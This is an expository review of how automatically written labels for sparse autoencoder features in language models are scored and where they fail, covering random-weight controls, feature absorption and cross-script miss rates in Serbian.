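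Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and each snippet into vectors, and snippets rank higher the closer their vectors are to the label's. The score is again the probability that a snippet on which the feature fires ranks above one on which it doesn't.

Both scores concern the snippet as a whole, so a label can score well if it has the right subject but is wrong about the token. A label about words for movement or progression had an embedding score of 0.74 but a simulation score of 0.04. Most of the firing snippets mentioned movement, but the scorer picked the wrong words in them. A good label can also get a low score. A feature that fires on "plus" had a label about conjunctions and logical operators, which scored 0.73 in simulation but 0.43 by embedding. A sentence about potato bread that begins with "Plus" fits this label because it contains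 a conjunction, but the sentence as a whole is about bread.

Another reason for caution is that AUC, the ranking measure behind both scores, was among the methods that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks.

### Cost, and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer except for embeddings. They also had people rate 81 labels against 700 snippets, on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to describing the activation of the tokens. The last column gives the rank correlation between each score and the average human rating.

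| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | no estimate | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The figure for simulation applies only if the scorer can predict a whole passage in one pass, which requires probabilities that the providers of leading commercial models do not release. Predicting one token at a time costs $18,700 with Llama and about $219,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Writing the labels costs about $20 for 100,000 features, far less than even detection and fuzzing.

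Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, but those ratings may share fuzzing's failure to penalize labels that are too broad. A person judging whether a label describes the marked tokens in a snippet has little reason to lower its rating because it also fits many other texts. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since a disagreement between scores often shows what is wrong with a label.

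*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found fuzzing the least reliable of the methods it tested. The study estimated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When the researchers paraphrased the labels, simulation and detection had values between 0.82 and 0.93, while fuzzing had 0.24 on one model and 0.27 on the other. When they drew a new random set of firing examples from the same corpus, no method exceeded 0.35, and simulation fell to about zero. Average scores over all features were much steadier, so the instability is most serious for claims that rely on one feature's score, such as a claim about a "deception" feature.

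### Testing a label as a claim

Huang and colleagues used a stricter test, treating each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. They randomly sampled 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8 from those Bills and colleagues had published for GPT-2's neurons.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers recorded whether the neuron fired on these sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid.

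The neurons fired on 64 percent of the inputs that fit their labels (recall), but only 50 percent of the inputs on which they fired fit the label (precision). Huang and colleagues swap these two names. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect label, was 0.56. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.

F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with the original simulation score, but a strong correlation was unlikely because all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. The low precision is more informative, because these were supposed to be the best labels in the collection.

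The errors often followed a pattern. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on days that followed the word "on", but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". In a sample of 100 labels with errors of this kind, at least six involved opposites. More often, the neuron fired on a second coherent set of inputs unrelated to the label.

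These results come from neurons and may overstate the problem for SAEs, whose features are supposed to be polysemantic less often. The test also counts any activation above zero as a firing, however weak, while a simulation score depends mostly on strong activations.

Some labels were too vague to test reliably. More than 30 percent of the labels in the collection contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Labels of the form "a general thing, specifically a narrower thing" have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues include one in the instructions for their detection scorer: "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the sample answers, a snippet about a tackle and a guard fits this label and a snippet about a defensive end does not, although all three are football positions other than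 tight end. A scorer has to decide how broadly to read such labels, and two scorers may decide differently.

All of these tests use the feature's recorded activations as the correct answers, so they measure how well a label predicts when the feature fires. They don't measure what the model does with the feature. Both Paulo and colleagues and Huang and colleagues built separate tests for that.

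## What does a high score show?

Researchers often take a high label score to mean that the SAE has found something the language model learned. One way to test this is to run the same procedure on a model that has learned nothing. If the labels still score well, a high score isn't evidence of learning.

### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

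- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so that the same word entered as a different vector each time

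The noise version was the control, where labels should fail. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them, mostly by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Heap and colleagues also published details of randomly chosen features, two from each of eight layers. The table gives averages over those 16 features for four of the versions. The last column measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, and is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token.

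| Version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model | Average score | Average spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Many features in the random models respond to a single word or symbol. One fires on "vegetables", has a label that names the word, and scores 0.960. Another fires on the ampersand and scores 1.000. A random model can produce such features because it gives the same token a similar vector each time, and an SAE can find that vector's direction. The noise control removes this regularity, and its scores fall to chance.

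Heap and colleagues give an argument for why structure in the input can survive random weights. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active concepts, so that x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each concept is present and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE may still find them. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

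This argument is also the best reply to the result from Heap and colleagues. The label "vegetables" accurately describes the feature, so the high score is correct, but it doesn't show whether training put the feature there. Heap and colleagues accept this and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. The limitation is serious for claims about a model's goals, because a feature labeled "deception" might respond only to the word "deception", and a model with random weights could have such a feature too.

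Other evidence suggests that trained models do have different features from random ones. In the trained model's published sample, the average spread rises from 0.14 in the first four of the eight layers to 0.52 in the last four, while in the fully random model it stays near 0.1. The trained model also has features that fire on many different tokens and still score well, such as one for parts of surnames (0.900). Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork has no token of its own, so a random model can't get it directly from the input.

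The overlap in scores between trained and random models also depends on model size. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smaller models.

A few of the published labels are wrong but still score highly. In the fully random model, a feature that fires on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir", is labeled "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946. In the trained model, a feature that fires on "Kre" in names such as Kreiger has a label about words starting with "Re" and scores 0.961. These scores are misleading about the features themselves as well as about what the model learned.

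### SAEs with random parts

Another control leaves the language model intact and restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, both in the ordinary way and with three different restrictions. In the first restricted version, they fixed the features' directions (the decoder) at random. In the second, the directions could change, but their cosine similarity to the random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more. In the third, they fixed the encoder at random, so training could adjust only each feature's direction and its threshold for firing.

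They compared the SAEs on label scores and two other common tests. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how well that feature alone classifies new texts. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. For example, after an edit to "Paris", the model should place the city in Japan but still give French as its language.

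The study's headline figures are close. The best crippled SAE scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained one on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these figures do not all come from the same SAE, as the results for one SAE type on Gemma show:

| | Fully trained | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
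| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The match on editing depends on the SAE whose directions could move, and "nearly fixed" directions can still change a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times something learned. That learned part is large, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which caps the learned part at about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, which supports their view that these tests depend little on what the directions learn.

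The fixed encoder is the more demanding control for labels, because a label score concerns when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. Both SAEs with random directions had encoders that could still learn freely, so their good label scores are less surprising. With the encoder fixed, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore drop when firing is mostly random, though it is notable that almost a third of these features still get a passable label.

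The editing test's score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one crippled SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about whether random features are as good as learned ones.

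Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random starts. Trained SAEs did significantly better than the crippled versions in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, in 21 of 30 on probing, and in 20 of 30 on editing. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train those three versions alongside it and report the gap on each test.

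### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a set of 3,200. Some directions appeared in about 6 percent of activations, and the rarest appeared in about 3 in a million. The researchers gave each SAE the correct number of features, 3,200, and the correct level of sparsity.

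All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. In a simpler version where all the directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67 percent of the variance.

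The small SAE from the start of this report shows how an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong directions. It rebuilt the activation (2, 1, 0) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6, 0). An SAE with the true directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), would rebuild it equally well. It would also use two active features whose values add up to 3, so its loss would be the same. The losses of the two SAEs can differ only on other activations, such as those in which one true direction appears alone. If a direction is rare, the training data contains few of these.

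The artificial data may be harder than real activations because its active directions are more crowded. About 20 are active in a space of 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. The main Gemma experiments had 160 features for 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every 14. But the artificial data is also easier in that its directions appear independently of one another, while real concepts often occur together.

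Explained variance is also misleading for some language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes how these models produce a few extremely large values that depend little on the text. A single direction can then account for up to 99.9 percent of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction scores high even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

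The same direction distorts measurements of which features matter most. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to remove it from the reconstruction and record how much worse the language model's predictions become. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features by this measure had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

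A two-dimensional example shows why. An SAE can rebuild (10, 0) from one feature with direction (1, 0) and value 10, or from two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 8.33, because their second numbers cancel out. If training limits only the number of active features, it does not favor the single feature when the limit allows two. Removing one of the pair leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which adds a large error in the second position. The removed feature then appears very important, mostly because this particular SAE happened to use two features that partly cancel each other.

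Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed the problem. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. These results concern explained variance and importance rather than label scores, but they still matter for labels because researchers who can examine only a few features often start with the ones that seem most important.

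### Comparing features with human annotations

Some tests do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, replaced the written label with concepts that people had already marked in the data. They used two models that process images, CLIP and DINOv2, and two image collections, one of birds annotated for details such as belly pattern and one of everyday scenes annotated for the objects in them.

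For each concept, they searched for up to three features that together fire on the images with that concept and not on the others. The matching score is the F1 between the features' activity and the annotations. They then tested the matched features on pairs of images that differ in one respect. For example, an image-editing model gave a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one, or removed an umbrella from a street scene, and people checked the results. The second score rises when the features for an added detail switch on and the features for a removed one switch off.

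Both scores dropped clearly when the researchers used random activations or an untrained SAE with random weights in place of the trained SAEs. The score from the edited images fell to nearly zero. Of three older measures, one hardly changed, one did not distinguish the conditions on the bird images, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The two new scores can move in opposite directions. As one type of SAE grew larger, its features matched the bird annotations better but responded less reliably to the edited images. A feature that matches well on ordinary images could therefore be responding to something that appears alongside the concept, not to the concept itself. Larger SAEs also produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

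Unlike Heap and colleagues, they randomized only the SAE and always used trained image models, so the results don't show whether the scores would be lower for features found in a random model. The method also requires a list of annotated concepts, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. It can check whether an SAE found the listed concepts, but it can't validate a label for anything not on the list.

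### Finding the source of a failure

A low score is ambiguous too. It can mean that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer missed the pattern. One feature in the trained Pythia model, with a score of 0.713, looks meaningful but has the wrong label. All five of its published snippets mention the company Procter & Gamble, while its label describes "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words".

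Kim and colleagues built a tool, DECODE, that helps people sort such cases. It covers two errors by the explainer, missing a surface pattern and missing the context, and two kinds of SAE failure. In the first kind of failure, the feature fires on a mixture of texts with no common pattern. In the second, two features divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, each might fire on some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two groups. Each of the two features may look sensible and score well when examined alone.

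A person using DECODE first compares pairs of features with similar directions. The person then reads the snippets for each remaining feature, looks for a pattern, and checks it against labels from three explainers and scores from three methods. If the person sees a pattern that the labels miss, the explainer is at fault, and if there is no pattern, the SAE is at fault. A classifier trained on these decisions then sorts the rest of the features. Kim and colleagues tried the system with three experts on an SAE with 16,384 features.

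DECODE has no category for errors in the scores themselves. The three scoring methods serve as evidence, and users can spot a problem when the scores disagree, but a wrong label that scored well on all three would go unnoticed until someone read the snippets.

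## What do the strongest examples leave out?

Top-activating examples are a small and unusual part of a feature's activity. Most of the activity is weaker, and an explainer shown only the top examples never reads it. A label based on those examples can be wrong in two ways. The feature may also fire on text that the label doesn't mention, which lowers the feature's precision as a detector of what the label describes. Or the feature may not fire on text that fits the label, which lowers its recall.

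### Labels from the top and from the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested how much the choice of snippets affects precision. For more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B, they had the explainer write labels from the strongest snippets only, from a random sample of all snippets where the feature fired, and from a sample with equal shares from each part of the activation range. They scored every label on their usual test set of 100 firing and 100 silent snippets. The table gives the median scores. A label for a different feature scores 0.51 on all three tests.

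| Snippets shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all firings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal shares from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest firings only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The medians are close, but the labels differ more when the results are split by how strongly the feature fired. With labels from the strongest snippets, the scorer was better at rejecting snippets where the feature was silent, but worse at accepting snippets where it fired weakly. Accuracy fell for all the labels as the feature fired more weakly, but it fell most for these. Paulo and colleagues would have missed this weakness if they had tested the labels only on strong snippets, as researchers often do.

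A label that fits a feature's strongest firings may fit its weaker ones much less often. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, and its label fits 95 of the 100 strongest firings but 360 of the other 900, or 40 percent. Someone who checks only the strongest firings will measure the label's precision as 95 percent, but its precision over all the firings is 45.5 percent.

Paulo and colleagues describe one feature for which showing the explainer a wider sample helped and another for which it did harm.

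The first feature seems to be about buffers. From its strongest snippets, the explainer wrote a label that defined a buffer as something that "separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". From a wider sample, it wrote a label that covered buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy". The wider label scored 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

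With 100 snippets of each kind, a detection score of 0.74 means 148 correct answers out of 200. If the scorer rejected every silent snippet, it accepted only 48 of the 100 where the feature fired. For the wider label, the same calculation gives at least 86. So perhaps half of this feature's firings have little to do with buffers in the ordinary sense. The feature may respond to the letters "buff", a pattern neither label describes.

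The second feature is about food. From its strongest snippets, the explainer labeled it as food and food-related events, often leftovers, and this label scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. From the wider sample, the explainer wrote that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, hardly better than guessing.

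In this case the narrow label does fit most of the weaker snippets, which also involve food. A detection score of 0.89 means that the scorer accepted at least 78 of the 100 snippets where the feature fired, and those 100 were drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths. The explainer missed the food pattern, probably because it is less plain in the weaker snippets, and instead described small words that occur in almost any text.

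Neither way of sampling is right for every feature, and a researcher can't tell in advance which one will suit a given feature. Writing a label each way and keeping the one that scores better over the whole range would have worked for both of these features, but it requires labeling and scoring each one twice.

### Unrelated text among the firings

The problem is older than SAEs. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about something different in each corpus, and they called this an interpretability illusion. Combining the corpora would not necessarily have solved the problem. If the neuron fired most strongly on one corpus, its sentences would have filled the top of the combined list, and the patterns from the others would have been further down.

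Researchers have found similar neurons in networks that process images. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) divided neurons' activations into ranges and looked for the concepts that fit each range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, depending on the range. A label based on only the range with the strongest activations would have mentioned just one of these concepts.

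SAEs were supposed to reduce this mixing. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined how far they succeed, using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. They began with a feature that works well, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fires on "coffee", "espresso" and nearby words in English, and on the same passage in German and Japanese.

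Other labels did not match what the features responded to:

- A feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin".
- A feature labeled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fires just as readily on the exposure of a photograph.

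A common explanation for these three is that the feature responds to a string of letters or a single word, and the explainer described the most frequent meaning in its examples. The features may still be coherent. A feature for "coff" follows one simple rule, and a better label would state it. Ronge and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because SAEs were meant to find features that correspond to human concepts, and a string of letters isn't one. But a model has to process spelling, so we should expect some features of this kind.

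Ronge and colleagues list six other features that are active on more than 90 percent of tokens. One is labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" and fires on 96.7 percent of tokens. If one token in a thousand belonged to a discussion of climate change, the label's precision would be about 0.1 percent at best. Its recall would be close to perfect, because the feature is active on nearly all tokens, including those about climate change. Anyone who tested the label only on texts about the climate would see it pass every time.

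Some other features fire most strongly on the marker that the model receives at the start of every text. One, labeled "monetary values and financial information", reaches an activation of 156 on this marker, and another, with a label about weight loss and body shaping, reaches 100.5. The well-behaved coffee feature also fires on the marker, but only about as strongly as it does on text about coffee. Some features in this group fire orders of magnitude more strongly on the marker than on ordinary words, so a list of their strongest activations will contain little else unless researchers remove the marker first. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on the marker when they labeled features of Gemma, because they had learned that the SAEs were not trained on it.

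Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say they are not representative, so the study doesn't show how common such features are. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. That is a reasonable standard for relying on a label without checking it, but a less persuasive argument against SAEs in general, since rewriting the label could fix at least some of the failures.

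### Is the tail only noise?

Weak firings that don't fit the label may also have harmless causes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three after studying a feature that helps a two-layer model continue repeated patterns. If a text includes "blackboard" and later repeats "black", the feature fires on the second "black", and the model becomes more likely to predict "board".

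This pattern is simple enough for a computer program to find. Kissane and colleagues wrote one and compared its results with the feature's activations. When the feature was strongly active, the program nearly always found the pattern too. When it was weakly active, there were many firings where the program found nothing. They suggest these explanations:

- **The test is too crude.** Some of the firings were looser versions of the same pattern that the program could not recognize. These firings fit the concept, and the error is in the test.
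- **The SAE is too small.** It had roughly 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens. If the model has a concept for which the SAE has no feature, the SAE may rebuild it from weak amounts of several other features.
- **The model's own directions overlap.** Because of superposition, even a perfect SAE would have some weak firings on unrelated text.

A fourth possibility is that the tail contains weaker versions of the concept. Ronge and colleagues tested their well-behaved coffee feature on sentences at four levels of relatedness. The lowest level included a sentence about quantum fluctuations, the second one about people meeting in bistros before work, the third one about a woman choosing a macchiato over hot chocolate, and the highest one about a man drinking a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. Both the average and the highest activation rose with each level.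 For a feature like this, a weak activation on "bistros" indicates a related subject, and counting it as an error holds the label to too strict a standard.

If the test is too crude, the label's precision is higher than it seems. If the SAE is too small or the directions overlap, the label's precision really is low among the weak firings, though the label may still describe the feature's main role.

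Bricken and colleagues argued for focusing on strong activations because they have more influence on the model's predictions. Kissane and colleagues agreed, so they also weighted each firing by its activation. By that measure, most of the activity of the "board" feature came from real cases of the pattern. The same weighting improves the measured fit of the label for the invented feature from earlier. Suppose its 100 strongest firings have an average activation of 10 and the other 900 have an average of 1. The total activity is 1,000 + 900 = 1,900. The part that fits the label is 950 + 360 = 1,310, or 69 percent, compared with 45.5 percent when every firing counts equally.

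The weighted figure is better for judging the feature's overall contribution to the model. But someone who sees the feature fire on a particular token and wants to know whether the label applies there needs the unweighted figure, preferably for firings of that strength. One remedy is to ignore weak firings. If the researcher counts only the 100 strongest firings of the invented feature, the label fits 95 percent of them. This improves precision but excludes 360 of the 455 firings that fit the label, or about four-fifths.

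### Several labels for one feature

A feature that responds to several things could have several labels. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues doesn't allow this, but some later methods do. PRISM (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) writes several descriptions for each feature, according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a study of labels across languages. NeuronScope (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things.

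Extra labels make a description more complete. Suppose 50 percent of a feature's firings are about chess, 30 percent are about divorce, and the rest have no clear pattern. The label "chess" has a precision of 50 percent, and "chess" and "divorce" together have a precision of 80 percent. A long enough list of labels would reach 100 percent for any feature, even one that fires at random. A method that adds labels therefore needs a penalty for labels that match text where the feature does not fire.

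A feature with a list of labels is also less informative when it fires. If the labels are chess and divorce, the reader learns only that the text is probably about one or the other. To find out which, the reader has to read the text, which the label was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Silence on text that fits

Low recall is harder to notice than low precision. A person who reads enough snippets from the tail will eventually see the feature fire on text that doesn't fit the label. But reading more snippets where the feature fires will never show them the cases where it should have fired and did not.

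The usual tests can also miss low recall, as the label "the word stop" showed. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of their corpus. Suppose that a feature fires in 1,000 out of a million snippets, and that its label fits 800 of these and 2 percent of the other 999,000, which is 19,980. On a test with 100 snippets of each kind, a perfect scorer would accept 80 of the firing snippets and reject 98 of the silent ones, for an accuracy of 0.89, as good as the food label's score. Yet the feature fires in only 800 of the 20,780 snippets that fit the label, so the label's recall is about 4 percent.

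To measure recall, a researcher has to collect text that contains the concept, whether or not the feature fires. Kissane and colleagues could do this for the "board" feature because their program finds every case of the pattern. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases where the feature did not fire, and checked them all by hand. In each one, "board" was clearly the wrong next token, often because another repeated pattern in the text pointed more strongly to a different one. So the description "board has followed this token before" is slightly too broad, but the misses give no reason to doubt the feature.

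Most labels describe something that no short program can find, so researchers have to write or select the test texts. Ronge and colleagues did this on a small scale with a list of words related to coffee. In layer 27 of the model, a feature with the general label "words related to coffee" fired on "frappuccino" and "arabica" and on nothing else in the list. In layer 18, a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired mainly on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison. This label has both errors, since the feature fails to fire on some mentions of coffee and fires on something that is neither wine nor coffee.

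They also took five features from layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee, and chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. For the label about cafés and coffee culture, for example, they chose "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist". If the labels distinguished the features, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own ten terms. Only the general coffee feature and the café feature were. On the terms chosen for the drinks feature, three of the other four features were more active than it was.

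Isolated words are an unusual input for a language model, so a feature that needs context may match its label better in ordinary sentences. The drinks feature, for example, fired in "We drank coffee". The test shows that the feature's label leaves out a condition, but it gives little evidence of how often the label would fail in normal text.

### Feature absorption

One cause of missing activity is how SAEs are trained. In the earlier example, the feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because the sparsity penalty had merged two concepts. Researchers call this feature absorption, since the feature for a specific concept activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. A small calculation shows why training favors it.

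Suppose the model adds the direction (1, 0) to its activation for every word beginning with S, and also adds (0, 1) for the word "short". If we ignore everything else about the words, "snake" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). An SAE that matches the model has feature A with direction (1, 0) and feature B with direction (0, 1). On "short", both features fire with a value of 1, so the reconstruction is perfect. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2.

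In another SAE, the direction of B is (0.71, 0.71), which already includes the S. On "short", B fires with a value of 1.41 and rebuilds (1, 1) on its own, while A does not fire. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is only 0.14. On "snake", A fires and B does not, as before. The encoder can easily produce this behavior by computing A as the first number minus the second, which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short", and B as 1.41 times the second number.

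The second SAE has a lower loss, so training will tend towards it. Including S in B causes no errors elsewhere, because "short" always begins with S. The loss can be reduced in the same way whenever a specific concept always implies a general one. For example, a dog feature could fail to activate on "poodle" if a poodle feature also includes the dog direction.

The labels don't show that this has happened. The strongest examples for feature A are words such as "snake" and "seven", and the label "words beginning with S" fits every token on which A fires, so its precision is perfect. Its recall is imperfect because A doesn't fire on certain words that have features of their own. The top examples for feature B all contain "short", so its label will be "the word short", which doesn't mention the S. Someone who reads both labels would conclude that the model did not register the first letter of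 "short", but in this example feature B carries that information.

### One language in two scripts

Karne measured missing activity on a much larger scale by testing whether features still fire when the same sentence appears in another language. Serbian is especially useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. Two versions of a Serbian sentence can therefore have the same words and meaning but different letters.

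The study used 300 English sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into both languages. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and accepted 96 percent of the English ones, 91 percent of the Russian and 71 percent of the Serbian without changes. Most of their corrections involved only a few words.

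Karne then ran all the versions through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each sentence. To find features that respond to meaning, Karne kept those that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, alphabet and wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the labels. Another model sorted them, and Karne discarded the one-third that did not describe a topic or meaning, such as those about spelling or formatting.

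If a label such as "diseases and conditions" is right, the feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which it fails to fire. The table gives miss rates for four layers. Higher-numbered layers are closer to the model's output.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
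|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3 percent of English paraphrases and an average of 30.1 percent of the Serbian versions. They missed Serbian text in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.48. A feature labeled "musical instruments" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about moving a bow up and down, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian one. The reverse happened with the "diseases and conditions" feature, which failed to fire only on the Latin-script version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

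The comparison between English and Serbian somewhat exaggerates the difference. Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so those features were already likely to fire on other English and Russian versions of the same sentences. The selection did not use Serbian, so Serbian lacked this advantage. Karne therefore treats the rates for Serbian as upper bounds. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem, because the selection favored neither alphabet.

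The miss rates also combine low recall with low precision. Karne checked 60 misses by hand, judging whether the label described the feature's top-activating examples and whether the missed sentence contained the concept in the label. The labels fit the top examples at least partly in 92 percent of cases, but only 58 percent of the missed sentences contained the concept, even partly. One feature, labeled "historical events", fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. In cases like this the label already failed in English, because the feature was responding to something the label doesn't mention. Karne was the only judge and did not check the sentences on which the features did fire, so the study can't give a clean figure for recall alone.

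The misses could have several causes. Karne favors the explanation that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in the model's training. English makes up 40 to 45 percent of pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, Russian 6 to 7 percent, and Serbian less than 0.3 percent. One estimate puts Serbian use at about 70 percent Latin script and 30 percent Cyrillic. The miss rates rise as the text gets rarer, from English to Russian to Serbian in Latin script to Serbian in Cyrillic. This is a correlation across four kinds of text, and Karne doesn't claim to have established the cause.

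Token count is another possible explanation. Gemma needs about 2.3 tokens for a Serbian word in Cyrillic and 2.0 for the same word in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how many features the two versions shared. That calculation covered all active features, averaged over all layers, so it is weaker evidence about the labeled features at layer 53, where the gap between the scripts was largest.

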